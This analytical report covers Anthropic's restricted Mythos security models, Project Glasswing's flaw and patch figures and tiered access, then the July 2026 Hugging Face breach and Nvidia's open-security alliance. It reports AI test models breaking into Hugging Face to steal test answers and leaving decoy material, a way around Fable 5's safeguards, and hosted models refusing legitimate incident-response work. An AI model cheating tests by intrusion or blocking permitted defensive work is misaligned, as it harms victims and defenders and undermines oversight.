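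Anthropic gave fuller totals for its open-source results. It scanned more than 1,000 projects and got 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) but only 1,094 as serious (62.4%), so the model was much better at spotting flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic expected the full 6,202 to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that reviewers would confirm the unchecked ones as serious at the same rate.

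Software maintainers rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

In October Anthropic published a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by its partners between April and July, plus another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from 33 survey reports in which some partners said what they had found, and they sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's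 *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 released patches, or about 7% of the total. The real share may be higher, because it is unclear how many partners reported their patches.

### From finding to fixing

Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, for which Anthropic keeps a public ledger. In the standard process, one of six outside firms reproduces a flaw, rates it and writes a report for the project's maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidate flaws. Maintainers normally have 90 days after a report before the details become public. Until then, the ledger shows only a hash of the flaw's description, a code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

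The table compares figures that Openwall (2026), a security site, copied from Anthropic's dashboard in May with figures that Anthropic (2026) gave in November. The number of candidates for May comes from Anthropic's update instead. The counts include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
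| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number still waiting for one tripled.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the November ledger and 4,866 more marked as reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September.

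Both counts come from Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger seems to lag badly. Garrity noted in September that the dashboard counted 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. The dashboard's count has since risen by 208 in about two months and the ledger's by 15, so his conclusion that repairs have stalled is probably wrong.

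He also misreads the 1,654 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a flaw that Anthropic had already listed. The ledger is still badly kept, since duplicates and withdrawn entries make up 28% of it. His September review supports his worry better, because it found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

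VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject, but its central complaint holds up. Flaws are now easy to find but still hard to fix. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent by November. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked to see every finding. By then, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, so as many as 4,000 confirmed findings may have been waiting to be sent, although some will be duplicates or already known. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay.

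Flaws get repaired much faster when the people who find them own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses that then ran on a public model, users patched over 2,100 flaws. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. The effort had already scanned over 1,000 projects, and the $4 million in donations would pay about 27 engineers for a year at $150,000 each. In August Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security, but as credits for using Claude. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that credits help only projects that already have people to use them. OpenSSL's recovery after Heartbleed, by contrast, began with money for full-time developers.

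Since October, maintainers of approved projects have been able to request free scans, with the results sent to them without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid. An OpenSSL engineer said the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

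KIberblick's publisher runs its own small AI scanning project and checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison with Glasswing favors the smaller project, which could choose which software to scan and had few reports to handle, but it suggests that maintainers act on reports they can trust.

### Who could use it, from June to December

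On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations is a sensible way to protect many people with few admissions, but it rules out almost every small organisation, which can benefit only by using a partner's software. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

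A week later Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which sends risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Chosen defenders could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

Both models were withdrawn within days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government's evidence is not public,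 so this is only Anthropic's side of the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security industry.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. The episode showed approved defenders that they could lose the model overnight through no fault of their own, whereas Perspective's users got almost a year's notice. It also showed that a partner abroad depends on the US government's consent as well as Anthropic's.

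Anthropic then widened access in two steps. In August, it began letting customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions, which makes the service hard to use for attacks. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for approved professionals. The terms in force in early December, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), have three tiers.

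| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Also simulated attacks and writing exploits, with the target's permission | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
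| Specialized | Also attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with permission | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

All three include Mythos 5.2, the newest version. An independent researcher can therefore get Mythos for defensive work by showing a passport and possibly taking a selfie, which was impossible in April. One security researcher described in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon under the earlier programme.

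Price has also become less of an obstacle. Partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. A scan that uses 20 million input tokens and one million output tokens would have cost $625 with Mythos Preview, and costs $200 at Mythos 5.2's starting prices.

The remaining conditions are hardest to meet for organisations below Nather's poverty line, so those with the weakest security are the least likely to qualify. Applicants for the Defense tier must confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that the keys their software uses to reach the model expire within a week. From 15 December they need logins that resist phishing and may no longer use long-lived keys at all. These demands are reasonable, since a thief who stole a clinic's login would also get its access to Mythos.

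A clinic without technical staff might do better to hire a security firm that uses Mythos on its behalf. The firm needs separate approval for this, and Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff run the model and the customer gets only the finished work.

The company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) terms lists possible reasons for refusal, including a customer base made up mainly of military or police bodies, the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access, and the laws of the applicant's country, which a hospital, for example, cannot change.

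Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten attack exercises, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first message. In the Defense tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the Red Team tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic acknowledges still happens.

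OpenAI restricts access in much the same way. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, and Axios reports that only vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners get its security models without restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the two companies now help decide which defenders may use the strongest tools. A defender whom one company refuses can try the other, but both ask for proof of identity and of legitimate security work, so they are both likely to refuse an applicant who can't supply it.

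### The head-start argument

The argument for restricting Mythos is that it gives defenders a head start. If everyone got such a model on the same day, attackers could exploit a flaw as soon as they found it, while defenders would still be writing and distributing the fix. Giving the model first to the maintainers of widely used software lets them fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Those fixes then protect everyone who installs them, including people who have no access to the model.

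The clearest example is Firefox, where anyone who updated the browser got Mozilla's 271 fixes without applying for anything. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and perfectly imitate a bank's website. The library's developers have patched the flaw. Someone whose router uses wolfSSL is safer if the router's maker passes the patch on, even if they have never heard of wolfSSL or Mythos.

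How much protection this gives depends on how long the head start lasts. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, which would give defenders between eight and fourteen months from the April launch. A flaw is closed in time only if

time to find + time to report + time to patch + time to install < head start

An eight-month head start lasts about 35 weeks. If the model finds a flaw in week 3 and the maintainer hears of it in week 10, a patch could be ready by week 12. A clinic that takes eight weeks to install it would be protected by week 20. If review delays the report until week 30, the same steps leave the clinic exposed until week 40, about five weeks after the head start ends. Anthropic's own average for patching a serious flaw is two weeks, so a long review queue can use up far more of the head start than patching does.

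At the autumn pace of roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to deal with the 4,458 reported flaws that were unpatched in November. The true backlog is smaller, because many of those reports had not been checked by outsiders and some will turn out to be wrong. Even so, the head start has helped Firefox and companies that repair their own code much more than it has helped projects run by volunteers.

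It also creates work for outsiders. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Each patch protects customers who install it promptly, but it also points attackers to a flaw in the systems of those who don't. Some sites were slow to fix even Heartbleed, a single, widely publicized flaw. A small firm now facing hundreds of less publicized patches will probably do worse.

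### Projects that were left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations to Project Glasswing. Many projects that the world depends on had to wait for someone else to scan their code and send them the results.

Daniel Stenberg leads cURL, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on. In May he received five findings that Mythos had labelled as confirmed. His team spent hours checking them and found one low-severity flaw, one harmless bug and three false alarms. By early November Anthropic had sent him about 45 more reports. Of the 34 whose outcome VulnCheck followed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still waiting for a verdict. In late October cURL began accepting low- and medium-severity reports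 only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources.

Anthropic can reply that a project does not need the model if someone else runs it on the project's behalf, and maintainers of 680 projects have received reports this way. This reply is fairly convincing for cURL, because its code had few vulnerabilities left to find. The lack of direct access probably reduced its users' security very little, although the false alarms took up its maintainers' time. With direct access, Stenberg's team could have told the model which parts of the code attackers can reach and discarded weak findings before writing them up.

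The reply is weaker for obscure projects, which may have more flaws and fewer people to fix them. The free scanning service favours established projects that matter to infrastructure, and Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. This avoids sending volunteers more reports than they can handle. It also excludes projects that need an engineer more than another scan, such as those where one unpaid person maintains code that thousands of small firms use.

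### Flaws that public models can find

Keeping Mythos from attackers gives defenders no extra time to fix a flaw that a public model can also find. Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, and it made this point when it argued against the government's order. AISLE's system was finding old flaws in OpenSSL months before Glasswing began.

Anthropic answers that public models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at exploiting the ones they find. Mozilla's tenfold increase supports this, though the two versions of Firefox contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

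The objection weakens both the case for restricting Mythos and the complaint that the restriction leaves small firms less protected. Where a public model can do the same work, a small firm excluded from Glasswing has lost little. The restriction matters only for the flaws that Mythos can find, and the exploits it can build, that public models can't. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners knows how many of those there are.

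### Code that nobody else will scan

From April to August, the most serious objection to restricting Mythos was that fixes to shared software such as Linux don't protect private code. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos to search their own private code from April, but a hospital outside the project could not use it to search its booking system. An attacker who later got a similar model would find the booking system's flaws still unfixed.

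Anthropic's response has improved over time. Its October terms let anyone use the public models to find flaws in their own source code, and Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan theirs. Public models may still block related work, such as analysing malware or proving that a flaw is exploitable. During a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hosted models refused a defender's requests for this kind of help. The Defense tier is meant to remove most of these blocks, but only for people who applied before they needed it.

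The hospital may also not own its booking system. If a supplier wrote it and keeps the code secret, the hospital can't scan the code with any model and has to persuade the supplier to scan it. Wider access to Mythos would not help with that, because the hospital lacks influence over the supplier.

### What would show whether outsiders were safer

Researchers could measure how much of a head start the restriction gave by running the public models of April 2026 on the code where Mythos found flaws. Anthropic's ledger makes this possible because each description, once published, identifies the exact version of the code. If the public models found 80% of the flaws, the head start applied to only the other 20%. The models must predate the fixes, or they may have learned about the flaws in training.

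Researchers should next measure who installed the patches, and when. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, and the same method would work for many of the flaws in the ledger. Researchers should report results separately for small and large organisations, because if every bank but few clinics install a patch, the safety gap between them widens even as total harm falls.

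VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but we would also expect few exploited flaws if the fixes had arrived first. To distinguish between these explanations, it would help to know whether the attacks came before or after each patch, and how often attackers exploit similar flaws found by other people.

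For private code, Anthropic could publish how many organisations applied for each tier, how many it refused, and their size and country. Researchers could also use the delays in the Red Team tier as a rough experiment, comparing break-ins at organisations that got access early with those at similar ones still waiting.

That comparison would show how much access helps one organisation while attackers still lack the model. It would not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, including attackers. The closest test of that will come when somebody releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards. If attacks on small organisations then rise sharply through flaws that Glasswing had not yet fixed, but rarely through those it had, the head start protected outsiders. If attacks barely change, the restriction kept a useful tool from outsiders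 for months and gave them little protection.

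## The Hugging Face breach: when hosted models refused a defender

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's staff used AI to investigate, but the first models they tried refused much of the work because the evidence contained real attack code. Anyone could buy access to those models, and Hugging Face could afford them. The filters that enforced the provider's usage rules blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

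### Reading 17,000 events

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what had happened in what order, which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and which activity was a decoy. Any stolen key they missed could have let the attacker back in.

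They first sent the material to hosted models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that Hugging Face did not name them until its full report on 27 July. Hugging Face wrote in that report that the models "refused a large part of that work".

The investigators then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The attacker had cut its commands into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators found after reproducing the key. GLM 5.2 helped them decode the commands and build a tool for browsing the attacker's actions.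 The full report, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions and concludes that the only customer content the attacker reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

Hugging Face says that AI did in hours what would usually take days. That comparison is with ordinary methods, so it doesn't show that GLM 5.2 was better at the job than Claude, which refused much of it. Hugging Face also doesn't say in its disclosure how much time it lost to the refusals.

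Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. A hosted model would have received them even if it had answered every question. Removing them first would have been difficult because many were in the scrambled text that the investigators needed the model to decode.

### What the filter could not see

An investigator asking what a malicious script does and an attacker asking why it isn't working both have to submit the script. They differ in who they are and how they will use the answer, but a filter that reads only the text cannot check either, and an attacker can claim to be an investigator.

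Hugging Face may not have broken any rule. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explained in July that the filters block requests that "may indicate" prohibited or high-risk use, so they also stop some permitted work. Anthropic also deliberately gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its other models. The US government had found Fable's safeguards too easy to get around weeks before Hugging Face found them too strict. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the government's order in June, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

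There had been warnings before the breach. Rob T. Lee, then chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried Fable 5 on routine investigative tasks, but the system passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to CSO reporting that longform.social reposted in June. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users, so the rate for investigators could be much higher. If one session in 1,000 involves a real attack, a filter could interrupt every such session and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

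Other defenders had the same trouble. Krell, who works at the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. He can do this only while Anthropic keeps the older model available.

A filter might work better if it gave more weight to the output the user requests. A list of the passwords in a stolen file, or a timeline of an attack, is little use to the attacker. Requests to decode malware are harder to judge, because a criminal might submit someone else's malware to learn how it works.

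### Would a verified account have helped?

Approval through Anthropic's verification programme might have made Opus more useful to Hugging Face in July, but it probably would not have done the same for Fable. On 17 July, Anthropic's article on its filters applied only to the Opus and Sonnet models, which suggests that the programme could not yet relax Fable's safeguards. Users approved through the ordinary application also still had some requests blocked, including those involving ransomware or bulk data theft, and the log of a break-in can easily look like such a request.

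Anthropic does not seem to have responded publicly to Hugging Face, but it has since made legitimate security work easier. It expanded its verification programme. In September it also released models that could give some users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). An investigation that would have hit ten blocks might still hit four. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to relax the filters. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests to different models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

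Hugging Face could now apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, which covers incident response, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. It would have to apply before an attack, because Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and even that would be late in a break-in that lasted four and a half days.

After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders and encouraged others to apply. Hugging Face was by then helping OpenAI investigate what OpenAI's models had done, so its admission is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would admit an organisation it wasn't already working with.

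Lee, who co-wrote a review of the breach for security chiefs, argues on the SANS Institute's website that defenders should test an open-weight model before they need one, and that a procedure for requesting exceptions is no substitute. He is right about organisations that can run such a model. For a clinic with a paid Claude account and no graphics processors, getting approval early is more realistic, even though the clinic would have to send its logs to Anthropic, which could withdraw the approval.

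### Should hosted models keep their filters?

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026).

Sacks has a point about models that have an open equivalent. A filter on Opus 4.8 does little to stop a criminal who can run GLM 5.2, which Forlini describes as on a par with it. The filter may still slow down people who lack the hardware to run GLM 5.2, and a hosted provider can notice suspicious customers and ban them. The argument is weaker for Fable 5, which could do more than any open model of the time, so its filters denied attackers capabilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

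The breach is also a poor example of criminals evading the rules, because the models behind it were OpenAI's, running with reduced refusals and without the usual filters so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking ability. Hugging Face had first assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. If anything, the breach is a reason to keep filters on the strongest models when the public uses them.

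*When guardrails go wrong*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, objects to refusals like those Hugging Face encountered but argues that models should still refuse to help with self-harm or plainly criminal acts. That distinction is much harder to draw for a log full of attack code than for a question about hurting someone, so checking the user's identity is more promising here than rewriting the rules.

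Some proposals would ban Chinese models in the United States. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that such a ban would have taken away the tool that worked in this incident. He accepts that these models could contain backdoors (hidden flaws that someone could exploit later). An organisation can reduce that risk by cutting the model off from the internet and checking its conclusions against the logs, if it has staff who can read them.

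### What it takes to run GLM 5.2

Anyone may download GLM 5.2 and use it commercially, but it is far too big for an ordinary computer. goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) puts it at 753 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are active at a time, while Forkast gives a total of 744 billion. Hugging Face used a version that Nvidia had compressed to roughly four and a half bits per parameter. The compressed weights take up about 420 gigabytes, and the model needs additional memory for the text it processes.

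The cost estimates below assume $3 an hour to rent a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and $4,000 to buy a Spark, the small desktop computer Nvidia began selling for about that price in 2025.

| Way to run the compressed model | Memory | Approximate cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rented processors | 640 GB | $580 a day | Someone has to set them up, ideally before an attack |
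| Four Spark computers | 512 GB | $16,000 to buy | Slow with large logs |
| A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors | 2,300 GB | Several hundred thousand dollars | Idle most of the time in a small organisation |
| Another company's hosted copy | None needed | A charge for each use | The logs and stolen credentials go to the host |

Renting for a five-day emergency would therefore cost about $2,900, which many medium-sized firms could pay. Keeping the same processors running all year would cost about $210,000. An organisation can avoid this expense by rehearsing once, saving the configuration and renting again only when it needs to. The logs would be stored on a cloud company's machines, but no AI provider would read or filter them.

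Expertise is harder to hire at short notice than processors are to rent. Running open models is Hugging Face's business. More than 130 people signed its technical report, in addition to the four named authors, and according to Lee its staff rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. A school that could pay for the processors would still need somebody to collect the logs, query the model and recognise a wrong answer. Lee warns that the attacking models had left invented material among the evidence, including test code that looked like real malware.

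Under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, would be good enough for organisations without a large server. Another replied that four Sparks could run GLM 5.2 without costing a fortune, but didn't say whether the smaller model would be good enough. The answer matters to small organisations because a compressed model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Hugging Face could find out by giving the smaller model the same logs and counting how many of the stolen credentials it finds.

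Until somebody does that, small organisations will probably be better off with a shared service. A security firm or a national cybersecurity agency could keep a large open model ready and analyse logs for many clients, much as IFTAS matched images for small servers. Clients would have to trust it with their credentials, as they already trust the people they hire to investigate a break-in.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

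Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, used the breach to argue for open defensive tools. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that intend to develop and share them. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse and contain the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure credits the model only with the analysis, and the attacker's last recorded action came after the security team had cut off network access.

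The alliance started with nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SAP, and had more than 120 member organisations by September, according to MSSP Alert. Its members also include Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as absent.

Of the companies absent from the alliance, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open models that July, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the alliance because he worried that people would turn open-weight models into weapons. He wants mandatory safety tests for all AI models. But he does not object to working with competitors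 on security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia were among the founding members of an earlier group, the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google launched, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024).

Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in the alliance's message. An organisation that runs its own model needs chips and will probably buy or rent Nvidia's, whereas some large providers of hosted models can design their own, as Google does. In September Nvidia launched a free software platform for controlling AI agents and a design for the hardware to run it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026).

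Hugging Face is not neutral either. Its business depends on open models, and Nvidia has owned a minority stake in it since 2023, according to Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?*. Less than six weeks after the alliance's launch, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy the whole company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). These interests cast little doubt on the refusals, which other defenders had also met, but they are a reason for caution about the broader claim that open models are the best remedy.

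Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could also affect access to open tools, because many defenders download their models from the platform. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to its rivals, but that promise became harder to assess in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (Pragya, 2026) describes him as a strong advocate of open models and reports doubts about whether his successor will share that view. Defenders who already have a copy of GLM 5.2 would keep it whatever Nvidia decided.

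### What the alliance has delivered

At the launch, Nvidia released NOOA, a framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Many of the other contributions Nvidia listed were its partners' own projects. One was Hugging Face's Safetensors, a useful file format that predates the alliance by years and prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code. In September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The members have also proposed an exchange where organisations could learn confidentially from each other's AI security incidents.

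The most substantial joint product was Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia, Microsoft and other members released on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes it as a set of free tools that test AI models for risks and help developers reduce them through further training. Its underlying list of risks also forms part of a public safety index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests, so it could show defenders which hosted models refuse too much if the legitimate requests include real attack logs.

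These tools are mainly for companies that build models or agents. A clinic under attack would still need hardware and an investigator.

Several security specialists doubted from the start that the alliance would achieve much. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* quotes Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, who wants the leading AI developers to join and the industry to agree who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 objects that anyone with enough skill can strip the safety controls from a model they run on their own machine. He is right, and no shared toolkit will prevent that. The same freedom to run a model without its owner's controls made GLM 5.2 useful to Hugging Face.

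John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks that many such initiatives try to set standards before governments can legislate. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, more or less agreed when he told an audience in Prague that the company was trying to "get in front of this conversation" about new laws. Asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, he pointed to its size and to the hundreds of companies waiting for approval to join, according to Tech.eu. A long list of members is weak evidence that they will share anything valuable with their competitors. A better test would be whether the next small organisation that suffers a breach can get its logs analysed within a day without needing anybody's permission.
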